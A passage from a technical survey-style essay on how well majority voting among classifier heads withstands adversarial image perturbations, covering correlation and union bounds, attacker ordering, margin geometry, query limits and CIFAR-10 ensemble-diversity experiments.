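| 3 | 3.8% | 4.7% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 11 | 0.07% | 2.03% | 14% |
| 21 | 0.0007% | 2.00% | 12% |
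| No limit | 0% | 2% | 9.8% |

The true failure rate never falls below 2%, because no vote can recover an image that fools every head. With eleven heads, the rate is already close to that minimum. For 21 heads, the independence formula predicts about seven failures per million attacks, but the real number is about 20,000. Theorem C.7 errs on the safe side, overestimating the failure rate by a factor of about five.

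The effective number of heads in this model, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is at most 6.6. Seven independent heads with $p = 0.118$ would produce a wrong majority 0.5% of the time, a quarter of the true minimum rate. So treating $k_{\text{eff}}$ as a count of independent heads would still make the vote look safer than it is.

To reduce the 2%, a defender would have to make the backbone harder to attack or give some voters different backbones.

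### The same correlation, different failure rates

No proof that uses only $p$ and $\rho$ can replace the 9.8% with something closer to 2%. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, studies a language model that answers the same yes-or-no question many times and takes the majority answer. Each question has its own success rate, and the answers to it are independent once that rate is fixed. The same mathematics applies to heads, where each attacked image has its own fooling rate and the heads fail independently given the image.

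This description is reasonable when a defender trains the heads separately, by the same random procedure, on one backbone. If the attack doesn't depend on those particular heads, the probability that the next head is wrong depends only on the altered image, and errors are correlated only because some images fool heads more often than others. With an unlimited number of heads, the vote is wrong on every image whose fooling rate exceeds one half, right on every image whose rate is lower, and wrong half the time when the rate is exactly one half.

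The following three attacks all have $p = 0.118$ and $\rho \approx 0.15$. The last three columns show how often the majority is wrong.

| Fooling rates of the images | 3 heads | 21 heads | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on 2% of images, 10% on the rest | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 25% on 47% of images, zero on the rest | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Just over 50% on 9.8% of images, 7.6% on the rest | 6.4% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

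The attack in the middle row does the most damage to three heads and none to a very large vote. With the attack in the bottom row, a very large vote does worse than a 21-head vote, because adding heads makes a wrong majority more likely wherever the fooling rate is above one half.

Liu proves that the limiting level of Theorem C.7 is the true worst case as long as a head is wrong at most half the time when another head is wrong. The bottom row shows how to approach this worst case. At higher correlations, the exact worst case is lower than the theorem's limit. With $p = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, for example, the bound in Theorem C.7 levels off at 88%, but Liu's formula gives 74%.

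For three heads, $p$ and $\rho$ constrain the vote's failure rate much more tightly. Liu shows that the highest and lowest possible rates differ by $2p(1-p)\rho(1-\rho)$, which is at most one eighth. In the example, these rates are 7.4% and 4.7%, both well below the 24% given by Theorem C.7. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to votes among few heads, even where its limit is exact.

A smoother model avoids these extreme cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which concerns the choice of language models for an ensemble, gives each voter a score that is partly a shared random factor and partly the voter's own noise. Both parts follow the normal distribution, and a voter is wrong if its score falls below a threshold $c$. If $r$ is the correlation between scores, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below $x$, a very large vote fails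 with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{r}}\right), \qquad \text{where } \Phi(c) = p.$$

The correlation $r$ between scores is larger than the correlation $\rho$ between errors. For $p = 0.118$ and $\rho = 0.15$, $r$ is about 0.33 and the vote's failure rate levels off at about 1.9%. For $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the rate levels off at about 10%, compared with the bound's 34%. The actual failure rate could be higher in both cases, because an attack need not spread its errors this smoothly. A defender would learn more from counting the wrong heads on each attacked image than from the average correlation, because the counts show how many images fool most of the heads.

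### Uncorrelated heads can still fail together

When $\rho = 0$, the bound in Theorem C.7 becomes $p(1-p)/\big(p(1-p)+k(\tfrac12-p)^2\big)$, which falls only in proportion to $1/k$, not exponentially. It therefore gives about the same head count as Chebyshev's inequality. For $p = 0.3$ and a one-in-a-million target, Chebyshev's inequality gave 5.25 million heads, compared with 159 from the exponential bound.

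The reason is that zero correlation only restricts heads two at a time. Suppose an attack fools each of two heads with probability one half, independently, and fools a third head exactly when it fools only one of the first two. Any two of these heads are independent, but together they determine the third, and the attack always fools either none of the heads or exactly two. The majority is therefore wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% for three fully independent heads. Examples of this kind go back to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein.

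Larger votes show the same effect at lower fooling rates. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) derive the highest possible probability that at least a given number of events occur, when all events are equally likely and every pair is independent, and construct distributions that reach it. For 159 heads with $p = 0.3$, their formula gives a worst-case failure rate of 3.1%, compared with 0.07 in a million under full independence. The corresponding attack fools 46 or 47 heads on about 97% of images and exactly 80 heads, the smallest majority, on the other 3%. So if heads are only assumed to be uncorrelated, a better inequality could not remove the slow $1/k$ decline.

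In the model of image-specific fooling rates, separately trained heads cannot produce this pattern under an attack that ignores them. Zero correlation in that model means that every image has the same fooling rate, so the heads are fully independent. The pattern requires some coordination, either from a defender who trains the heads jointly or from an attacker who counts votes and stops at 80. Methods that push heads to disagree train them jointly, so a low measured correlation after such training is weaker evidence than it appears.

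### Predicting the vote from disagreement

Worst cases leave open how real networks behave. *How many classifiers do we need?*, by Kim, Theisen and colleagues, tries to predict the error of a large vote from three classifiers. For each input, let $W$ be the share of classifiers that are wrong. Three quantities matter:

- **Average error $L$** is the average of $W$ over all inputs.
- **Disagreement $D$** is the probability that two classifiers drawn at random give different answers.
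- **Polarization $\eta$** is the share of inputs with $W > 1/2$, divided by the average of $W^2$. It lies between 0 and 4.

The average of $W^2$ is the probability that two randomly drawn classifiers are both wrong. With two classes, the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so this probability is $L - D/2$. Multiplying this probability by $\eta$ gives the share of inputs on which more than half of the classifiers are wrong, which is the error rate of the majority vote when there are two classes.

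With more classes, two classifiers can also disagree because they choose different wrong classes. A correction $\varepsilon$, equal to the probability of this divided by $2L$, allows for it. If $L$, $D$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ come from three classifiers, the predicted error for $N$ classifiers is

$$\eta\left[L+\frac{3(N-1)}{2N}\left(\varepsilon L-\frac{D}{2}\right)\right].$$

The factor in front of the inner bracket is needed because $D$ and $\varepsilon$ average over all pairs, including each classifier paired with itself. These self-pairs never disagree, and they make up a third of all pairs when $N = 3$ and a smaller share as $N$ grows.

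Kim and colleagues trained networks of several designs and sizes on CIFAR-10, usually five per configuration with different random starting weights. They tested them on the standard test images and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. Polarization was near or below 4/3 in most cases. Among ensembles whose networks fit their training data perfectly, all but one had a polarization below 4/3, and Kim and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general for such networks when they are trained independently. Error rates predicted from three classifiers were close to the measured error of votes with up to 20 networks, on CIFAR-10 and on several sets of small images of clothing and handwritten characters.

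The paper also plotted an older bound, based on Cantelli's inequality, that has the same form as the limiting level of Theorem C.7. This bound was far above the measured error of the vote, and even above the average error of a single network. So on ordinary images, shared errors do much less harm than a bound using only $p$ and $\rho$ would allow.

None of these tests used attacked images, and there are good reasons not to apply the 4/3 figure to them. The networks had separate backbones. The theorem behind the conjecture also assumes that the test inputs are independent of the ensemble, which is false once someone builds an image against it. Polarization is also easy to raise on purpose. In the paper's example, 51% of classifiers are wrong on every input, which gives a polarization of almost 4. An attacker who wants to defeat a majority with as little effort as possible would aim for a similarly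 narrow majority of wrong votes.

In an unlimited vote, the three attacks with $p = 0.118$ and $\rho \approx 0.15$ have polarizations of 0.67, 0 and 3.3, in the order of the table. If the 4/3 limit held under attack, the failure rate could be at most 4.0%, less than half of the 9.8% that Theorem C.7 allows. A defender could measure polarization on attacked images instead of assuming it, but the result would apply only to the attack used to make those images.

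## What changes when the attacker sees the heads first

Theorem C.6 of *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats an attack as a function that takes an image and returns a possibly random perturbation, and assumes that the heads fail independently under that function. This assumption suits an attacker who chooses a method before learning which heads it will defeat. An attacker who has the finished heads can instead try perturbations on them and keep one that fools a majority.

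If a perturbation of an image fools each of five heads independently with probability 0.3, it defeats the vote with probability 0.163. An attacker who can try ten independent perturbations has an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. With 21 heads, a single perturbation succeeds only 2.6% of the time, but at least one of 100 succeeds 93% of the time. Even against the 159 heads that were enough for a one-in-a-million target, the attacker would succeed after about 15 million tries on average. Someone with a copy of the heads can run that many, and using gradients makes the search far shorter.

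In symbols, with $\delta$ for a perturbation and the probability taken over the defender's random choice of heads,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\Pr[\delta \text{ defeats the vote}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{some } \delta \text{ defeats the vote}].$$

The tail bound limits the probability that a perturbation chosen without seeing the heads fools the majority. Against an attacker who sees the heads first, the defender needs to limit the probability that at least one allowed perturbation fools the majority. This second probability can be near one even when the first is tiny for every perturbation.

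*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) uses the game theory term "best response" for an attack that does the most damage to a known classifier. If the classifier is also the best one against that attack, the pair is a pure Nash equilibrium, and it makes no difference who chose first. But *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that such an equilibrium does not always exist when neither side randomises, so the order of choices can affect the outcome.

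### A bound that covers every perturbation

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This fact, the union bound, extends the tail bound to an attacker who can choose among $N$ candidate perturbations. Assume that each candidate, taken on its own, fools every randomly trained head with probability at most $p < 1/2$, and that the heads fail independently on it. The chance that any candidate defeats the vote is then at most $Ne^{-kD}$, so it is enough to have

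$$k \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\tau)}{D}.$$

The candidates need not be independent of one another.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the usual budget can shift each of the 3,072 values by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 options per value. $N$ is therefore $17^{3072}$, a number with 3,780 digits, and $\ln N$ is about 8,704. The target failure rate hardly matters any more, because $\ln(1/\tau)$ is only 13.8 for a target of one failure in a million. The table compares the head counts for that target.

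| Per-head fooling rate $p$ | One fixed perturbation | Every allowed perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | about 17,000 |
| 0.2 | 63 | about 39,000 |
| 0.3 | 159 | about 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 677 | about 427,000 |

The last column is an illustration, not a specification. Storage is not the main obstacle, since 100,000 one-layer heads with 6,410 parameters each have 641 million parameters in total, about twice as many as the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10.

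The obstacle is the premise that *every* candidate has a fooling rate of at most $p$. If even one perturbation transfers to most heads, the premise is false, and adding heads only makes that perturbation more certain to fool the majority. Pulfer and colleagues' DINOv2 attack produced such perturbations. Shi and colleagues also needed an assumption about every allowed perturbation, and that assumption often failed when the target class was "frog". Random testing cannot establish the premise, because a million perturbations are a negligible share of the $17^{3072}$ possible ones and the attacker will be searching for the exceptions.

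The union bound is also wasteful, because two nearly identical perturbations usually fool the same heads and the bound counts both. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) avoid counting perturbations by using a lemma by Moran and Yehudayoff. If a defender draws $k$ two-class heads at random from a large pool, then with high probability the share of correct heads in the sample is within a tolerance $t$ of the share in the pool, on every possible input at once. The necessary $k$ grows in proportion to $d^*/t^2$, where $d^*$, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of heads for which suitable inputs can produce every combination of answers.

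For linear heads on 640 features, $d^*$ is 640, regardless of the number of pixels in the image. If no allowed perturbation fools more than 30% of the pool, a tolerance of 0.2 is enough, and $k$ is 16,000 times a constant that the lemma does not specify. The condition on the pool is still as strict as before.

Montasser and colleagues also show how a defender could build such a pool with boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. After about $112 \ln M$ rounds on $M$ examples, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right on each example. A single CIFAR-10 image has $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, so boosting on all of them would take about 975,000 rounds. The guarantee assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is right on every version, and that the training method can get at least two thirds right under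 any weighting. Nobody could list that many images, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. Montasser and colleagues also prove that a defender who has only an ordinary training method sometimes needs a number of training runs that grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations.

### How far the attacker has to move

The union bound treats perturbations as items on a list, while a geometric model shows how large a perturbation must be to fool many heads together. In this model, each head is a two-class linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features. Every head has a weight vector $w_i$ of length one, and the features of an image lie at the same distance $m$, the margin, on the correct side of each head's boundary. A change $\delta$ in the features brings head $i$ to its boundary when $w_i \cdot \delta = -m$, and moving further in the same direction flips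 it. The shortest change that brings one head to its boundary has length $m$.

If the weight vectors of $r$ heads are perpendicular to one another, moving the input along one head's weight vector has no effect on the other heads. The attacker therefore has to move a distance $m$ in each of $r$ perpendicular directions, which by Pythagoras's theorem gives a total distance of $m\sqrt{r}$. Doubling this distance takes about four times as many heads.

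Real heads on one backbone learn the same task and will probably have overlapping weights. Let every pair of weight vectors have the same cosine $s$, which is 0 for orthogonal vectors and 1 for identical ones. The shortest successful change can be found as follows:

1. Let $u$ be the sum of the $r$ weight vectors. Its squared length is $r + r(r-1)s$, which equals $r\,[1+(r-1)s]$.
2. A change that flips all $r$ heads must satisfy $w_i\cdot\delta \le -m$ for each of them. Adding these conditions gives $u\cdot\delta \le -rm$.
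3. A vector can reach that value only if its length is at least $rm$ divided by the length of $u$.
4. A change pointing directly against $u$ reaches this minimum and treats all $r$ heads equally.

The required length is therefore

$$m\sqrt{\frac{r}{1+(r-1)s}},$$

which never exceeds $m/\sqrt{s}$. The fraction under the root has the same form as the effective number of heads in the correlation bound, with the cosine in place of the error correlation.

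To defeat a vote of $k$ heads, the attacker needs $r = (k+1)/2$. The table gives the required length as a multiple of $m$.

| Heads voting | Heads to flip | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 21 | 11 | 3.32 | 2.35 | 1.35 |
| 101 | 51 | 7.14 | 2.92 | 1.40 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 3.16 | 1.41 |

The first cosine column also has a practical limit, because a backbone with 640 features allows at most 640 mutually orthogonal weight vectors.

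Transfer tests can make overlapping heads look safer than they are. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* proves (Theorem 5.1) that an attack of length $\eta$ on one linear model lowers the margin of another model with unit weights by $\eta$ times the cosine between the two. At a cosine of $s = 0.1$, an attack of length $m$, just enough to flip one head, moves the others only a tenth of the way to their boundaries. Continuing in the same direction until the others flip would take a length of $10m$. An attacker who sees all the heads can flip them with a length of at most $3.16m$ by attacking along their common direction.

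The protection in this model comes from using many different kinds of evidence, and voting loses some of that protection. A defender could instead add the $k$ weight vectors together and use the sum as a single head. Flipping that head takes a change of length $m\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)s)}$, which is more than flipping the vote takes, because the attacker has to overcome the evidence of all $k$ heads instead of a bare majority. With 101 orthogonal heads, the combined head withstands changes of up to about $10m$ and the vote only $7.14m$. A vote could still do better with heads whose scores differ greatly in scale, as in the example of Devvrit and colleagues.

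The square-root growth also depends on how the perturbation is measured. The calculation uses Euclidean length, so a change aimed at one head leaves less of the allowed length for the others. The standard CIFAR-10 test instead limits the change to each pixel value separately, to 8 levels. If two linear heads use different pixels, the attacker can change all the pixels by the full 8 levels at once, so flipping both heads requires no higher limit than flipping the harder one.

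### Heads that use separate inputs

A defender can make the heads' gradients orthogonal by giving each head a different part of the input. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) does this in a detector of AI-generated images. The detector converts each image into frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it, and divides these among several models. Changing one frequency affects only one model, so the models' gradients are orthogonal on every image.

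Their Lemma 3.1 counts the mutually orthogonal directions in which an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can succeed. The idea is that an attacker who searches without gradients will find an adversarial example more easily if there are many such directions. The lemma builds on an earlier result by Tramèr and colleagues for a single model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss, with length $\lVert g\rVert$, and let $\gamma$ be the increase in loss that causes a mistake. If the loss is linear over the whole budget, a successful direction must have a component of at least $\gamma/\lVert g\rVert$ along $g$. Orthogonal directions have to share that component between them, so their number $A$ satisfies

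$$A \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

Now suppose the attacker must fool all of $k$ models that have equally long gradients and the same $\gamma$. Each direction must raise the sum of the losses by at least $k\gamma$. Because the gradients are orthogonal, the squared length of their sum is only $k\lVert g\rVert^2$. Substituting both into the single-model bound gives

$$A \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\,k\lVert g\rVert^2}{(k\gamma)^2} = \frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{k\gamma^2}.$$

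The number of directions falls by a factor of $k$. In the linear model, $\gamma/\lVert g\rVert$ is the margin $m$, and the limit on $A$ is the square of the ratio of the budget to the required length $m\sqrt{k}$. With a budget of $10m$, one model has at most 100 adversarial directions, four models together have at most 25, and 101 models have none.

The comparison is with one of the $k$ models, which uses only its share of the frequencies. A single model that added up the evidence from all $k$ would have the same reduced count.

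The factor of $k$ applies to a system that an attacker can evade only by fooling every model. For majority voting, the proof selects one set of about half the models and treats every direction as an attack on that same set. An attacker is free to use a different majority each time. Take three heads, each of which depends on one input value and flips when that value moves by 1. The perturbations

$$(1,\,1,\,-\tfrac12),\qquad(-\tfrac12,\,1,\,1),\qquad(1,\,-\tfrac12,\,1)$$

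are orthogonal, have length 1.5, and each flip two of the three heads. At that length, the lemma allows one direction against the vote, and a single head has two. The vote has three, so voting can increase the number of adversarial directions, even though the shortest successful perturbation is longer for the vote than for a single head.

According to Lemma 3.2, the reduction is larger, a factor of $k^2$, when the limit applies to each value separately. This cannot be right in general for models that use separate values, because an attacker can use the full budget against every model at once.

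Hooda and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who cannot see the models. An attacker with gradients needs only one successful direction, so reducing the number of such directions from 100 to 25 helps little. The method also needs highly redundant inputs. A network could detect generated images well from about 6% of the frequencies, but Hooda and colleagues know of no comparable representation for CIFAR-10. Their four-model version classified no attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

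### One perturbation that meets many conditions

To fool a majority of 319 heads, an attacker must find one perturbation that fools at least 160 of them. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) tested a similar problem, with many images and one network instead of one image and many heads. A multi-attack is a single perturbation added to every image in a set and chosen to move each image to its own target class.

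Fort used a standard network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, and picked each image's target class at random. The method averaged the images' losses for their target classes, then followed the gradient to reduce that average. At 224 × 224 pixels, 200 steps were enough to send every image to its target in sets of up to about 160. Larger sets produced more successes in total, although some images missed their targets. Lower resolutions allowed fewer simultaneous successes.

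If a random perturbation puts an image into its target class with probability 1/1,000, it does so for all 160 unrelated images at once with probability $10^{-480}$. The gradient search still found such perturbations. Fort reverses this reasoning to estimate how finely a network divides the space around an image. A multi-attack on 100 images requires roughly $1{,}000^{100}$, or $10^{300}$, separate regions of confident classification within reach. This is a toy calculation, but it shows why a low success probability for each fixed perturbation is weak protection against a search.

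The networks had no defences and the perturbations were well above 8/255, so the results do not show that an attacker could defeat 319 heads within the usual limits. In the linear model, too, many conditions require a large perturbation: satisfying 160 orthogonal conditions with equal margins takes one $\sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6, times as long as satisfying one condition does. The size of the perturbation therefore seems to be a greater obstacle than the number of conditions. Heads that share a backbone should be easier to attack together than unrelated images, because one change to the features can satisfy many of the conditions.

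Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and tested groups of one to ten against multi-attacks, which use one perturbation to send many images to their targets. Each attack used 128 images and 500 steps. The more networks a group had, the fewer images one perturbation could send to their targets. Fort averaged the networks' scores instead of having them vote, so the experiment supports combining separate networks but doesn't test a majority rule.

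An appendix to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* also tests joint attacks, on small decision trees. The researchers selected up to ten trees that disagreed as much as possible, and searched every combination of the trees' decision regions for inputs that would fool all of them. On six datasets of 100 examples each, the trees' accuracy on the attacked inputs rose as the attack had to fool more trees. However, defeating a majority vote is easier than this, because the attacker needs to fool only six of the ten trees. The researchers stopped at ten because the search time grows exponentially with the number of trees. An attacker with gradients can avoid that search.

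### Secret heads and limited queries

Keeping the choice of head secret until the image arrives can restore the order of choices that the tail bound assumes. Suppose a defender has two heads, and one perturbation can fool either but not both. If the defender always uses the same head, an attacker who knows which one always wins. If the defender tosses a coin after the image arrives, the attacker wins only half the time, even knowing both heads and the odds.

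*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. When both sides may randomise, the game has no duality gap, so neither side gains from knowing the other's probabilities in advance. This holds only if the attacker does not learn the result of the draw before choosing the image.

As in Bax's comparison, drawing one head at random works better than the full vote when a perturbation fools more than half of the heads, and worse when it fools fewer. A random draw therefore limits the damage from an attacker who can fool a narrow majority of heads, but loses the protection that voting gives when the attacker can't fool that many.

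Many systems would choose their heads once and keep them, so an attacker has time to learn about them from the system's answers. The networks of Shi and colleagues work this way, because the secret coin tosses take place before training. Their proof therefore has to show that the answers reveal almost nothing about any single network. They argue that one network can change the system's output only if the others are exactly at the threshold between an answer and an abstention, and that this is extremely unlikely for images chosen in advance. But an attacker who can adapt to earlier answers could look for images at that threshold. Shi and colleagues estimate that attacks that follow a decision boundary in this way need 10,000 or more adaptive queries, and their proof does not cover these attacks.

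*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives a limit that covers adaptive queries. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method, but does not know the training examples or the random choices made in training. The answers to $q$ yes-or-no queries can form at most $2^q$ different sequences, so a given attack method can end in at most $2^q$ different perturbation rules. If no fixed rule succeeds with probability above $\pi$, the attacker succeeds with probability at most $2^q\pi$.

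The same count gives a head requirement for a vote whose heads are secret. With $2^q$ in place of $N$, the union bound becomes

$$k \ge \frac{q\ln 2+\ln(1/\tau)}{D}.$$

At $p = 0.3$, the defender needs about 8 more heads for each yes-or-no answer the attacker receives, so allowing 1,000 queries requires 8,111 heads for a one-in-a-million target. If the system instead names one of ten classes, each answer adds about 26 heads. After 12,557 yes-or-no answers, or 3,780 class labels, the requirement reaches the 100,000 heads that cover every allowed CIFAR-10 perturbation, and further queries no longer raise it. A real attacker may learn much less from each answer than this calculation assumes.

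Secrecy helps more when the trained classifier is harder to predict. Głuch and Urbanke study a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. They prove that, on a simple two-dimensional problem, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because answers in one region reveal little about the others. They suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure.

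## Experiments that trained models or heads to fail differently

A defender can try to reduce shared failures during training. Researchers have trained voters with different methods, assigned them different wrong answers, penalised them for having similar weaknesses and given them different parts of the input. On CIFAR-10, such an ensemble has to compete with the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which labels 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255.

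### Three networks with different training methods

Devvrit and colleagues trained each of their three voting networks with a different published method. One used standard adversarial training, and the other two used TRADES and MART, variants that change the loss. Individually, the networks scored 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86% under a shortened version of AutoAttack. The attack budget was 0.03, or about 7.65 brightness levels, slightly below the usual 8.

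Earlier researchers had attacked votes by treating them as sums of scores, which have a gradient. Devvrit and colleagues developed attacks for the vote itself, and the most effective one works as follows:

1. Run the altered image through all the networks, and stop if the majority is already wrong.
2. Among the networks that are still right, find the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
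3. Take one small gradient step against that network, then return to step 1.

The table shows how often three different votes were right under each kind of attack.

| Voting networks | Attack on the summed scores | Attack on the weakest network |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.90% |
| Two TRADES, one standard | 64.95% | 56.03% |
| One TRADES, one MART, one standard | 65.22% | 57.32% |

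Mixing the training methods seems to add more than six points under the attack on the sum but adds only 2.4 under the attack designed for voting, so most of the apparent benefit came from using the wrong attack.

Voting among three copies of TRADES gained less than one point over a single copy. Summing their scores worked better, reaching 56.4% under AutoAttack, as the linear model predicts for heads with similar scales. Replacing one copy with the standard network improved the vote, even though that network was about seven points weaker on its own. The three networks evidently had only modestly different weaknesses.

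The experiment cannot show whether the networks failed independently, because independent and fully nested failures would give the vote almost the same error rate. Under attacks on the summed scores, the vote was wrong on 34.8% of images, compared with 34.4% expected if the failures were independent. If they were fully nested, so that every image that fooled a stronger network also fooled the weaker ones, the vote would fail as often as the middle network, which was wrong on 34.5% of images.

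Devvrit and colleagues also looked for the best three networks in a pool of seven. Attacking all 35 possible trios takes a lot of computation, so they built adversarial images against the individual networks and ranked the trios by how often at least two members still classified those images correctly. This ranking agreed moderately well with the results of full attacks. The best trio scored 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. Without that member in the pool, the best trio scored 59.2%, over four points more than any of the remaining six networks.

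In 2020, the score of 59.84% beat the best public model trained without extra data, which scored 56.17%. It is now more than 15 points below the leaderboard's best model. Running three networks also takes three times as much computation as running one. Since every vote had three members, the results do not show how much a fourth or fifth would add.

### Networks with assigned wrong answers

In *n-ML*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) trained networks to be fooled in different ways. They built images that ordinary networks misclassify as a chosen class, such as "bird", and trained each voter to give those images some other label, fixed in advance by a random table. For example, one network learns to output "ship" for images aimed at "bird", and another learns to output "truck". Every network also learns the correct labels of unaltered images. The system gives an answer only if enough networks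 agree, and otherwise rejects the image as a probable attack.

Sharif and colleagues made 36 altered versions of each CIFAR-10 training image, one for each of the nine wrong classes at each of four budgets up to 8/255. After training, the voters gave their assigned answers 99.99% of the time for altered images built on other ordinary networks. Their average accuracy on clean images was 92.93%, compared with 95.21% for ordinary networks.

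With nine voters and ten classes, each voter is assigned a different answer to any one attack, and none is assigned the class the attacker wants. An attacked image therefore gets each of the other nine labels once, including the correct one by accident. The per-head fooling rate is about eight ninths, far too high for a majority to recover the correct class, but no wrong class can win either.

This explains how nine networks accepted no wrong answers against an attacker who did not know about the defence, while still labelling 94.50% of clean images correctly. An adversarially trained network had 87.24% clean accuracy, and the attack fooled it 14.02% of the time. Because that network always answers, it was right on the other 86% of attacked images. The nine networks must have rejected nearly all of the attacked images, so anyone who can alter an image can make the system refuse it.

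Sharif and colleagues also compared how often the voters agreed on clean images with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Five networks with 92.93% accuracy and independent errors would all be right on 69.31% of images. All five were actually right on 84.82%, so their errors were highly correlated. The correlation is about 0.5 if difficulty varies smoothly from image to image (in a beta distribution), and about 0.7 if every network misclassifies certain images and the remaining errors are independent. Shared errors help here because a rule that requires unanimity loses less clean accuracy when the networks fail on the same images.

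Attackers who knew all the parameters did better. They took 40 gradient steps towards each wrong class and checked whether enough networks agreed on it. On traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes, these attackers succeeded at most 8.20% of the time against a vote of 18 networks, whose clean accuracy was between 86.01% and 93.19% depending on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the vote had no clear advantage over adversarial training. The method also needs many classes, because with only two there is just one way to reassign the wrong answers, and all the voters would have to learn it.

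On CIFAR-10, running 5 networks multiplied the classification time by about 3.6, running 9 by about 6.1, and running 18 by about 12.1. The white-box results predate AutoAttack and may be too favourable. Devvrit and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues used stronger attacks to defeat three other ensemble defences from this period, including one based on error-correcting codes.

### Penalties for similar weaknesses

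Many later methods add to the training loss a diversity term that penalises networks for resembling one another in some respect. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) compared six ensemble methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from eight ResNet-20 networks, a small standard design.

| Method | How it makes the networks differ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
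|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | Different loss gradients, plus smoothing | 83.15% | 9.10% |
| SoE | Uses the most confident network for each image | 82.19% | 32.68% |
| ADP | Different probabilities for the wrong classes | 82.14% | 35.53% |
| GAL | Different loss gradients | 80.85% | 36.76% |
| CLDL | Different predictions and gradients | 84.15% | 37.04% |
| DVERGE | Each network resists the others' weaknesses | 85.12% | 39.20% |

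All six scored below the single standard network in Devvrit and colleagues' pool, which reached 46.94% at a slightly smaller budget. The small size of ResNet-20 probably accounts for some of the gap, but using eight diverse networks did not make up for it. TRS did worst by far, even though it directly reduces gradient similarity, which controls transfer between linear models. AutoAttack does not need to transfer from one network to another, because it can follow the gradient of the whole ensemble.

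The way the networks' answers were combined mattered as much as the training. Deng and Mu also tried a rule that takes the highest probability any network gives each class. GAL's score fell from 36.76% to 9.26%, and CLDL's from 37.04% to 15.30%. Under this rule, a single confidently wrong network can decide the result. They did not test a majority vote.

The paper's own addition, iGAT, builds images that fool the ensemble as a whole and assigns each one to a single network for further training. Networks that already do relatively well on an image are more likely to receive it. iGAT also penalises the most confident wrong answer. It raised ADP from 35.53% to 40.36%, the best result in the comparison, but DVERGE and CLDL gained less than half a percentage point each. In a separate test with a 20-step attack, assigning the images to the networks that handled them worst lowered the ADP version's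 score from 46.25% to 41.31%.

*Learning from Peers* (2025) criticises ADP, GAL and TRS for updating all the networks together, because a change that helps one can harm another. It criticises DVERGE for updating each network separately, against its own weaknesses, and so neglecting attacks on the ensemble as a whole. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists another approach, by Cui and colleagues, that minimises the overlap between the members' vulnerabilities.

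Diversity can also conflict with the robustness of the individual networks. One way to make a network robust is to lower its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change for a given change in the input. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), in a chapter on ensembles, reports that this makes each network harder to fool but also makes the networks more alike, so attacks transfer more often. In the linear model, if the cosine between weight vectors rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in a vote of five heads, each head's margin has to grow by 29% to make up for the lost diversity. The chapter's method, LOTOS, restores some of the diversity and lowers the transfer rate. The reported gains are against black-box attacks and random noise.

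A newer ensemble, *CEAR* (2026), combines diversity training with smoother decision boundaries. Its transfer test attacked one network at a time and measured how often the altered images succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, the success rate was 46%, compared with 60.10% for an earlier ensemble called SWEEN and 96.56% for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. If each head were fooled 46% of the time and the failures were independent, a majority vote would still need about 4,300 heads to reach a one-in-a-million failure rate. By comparison, the leaderboard's best model is wrong on only about 25% of images under a direct attack with a slightly larger budget.

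Different internal features don't guarantee a better ensemble either. *DeepTrust* (2025) combined Android malware detectors that represent their inputs differently. Under attack, an ensemble of two detected 14.7% of the malware, less than a single detector did. A cascade, which runs detectors in order and moves to the next only under set conditions, detected 22.2%, so this diversity helped or hurt depending on how the detectors were combined.

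### A separate part of the input for each network

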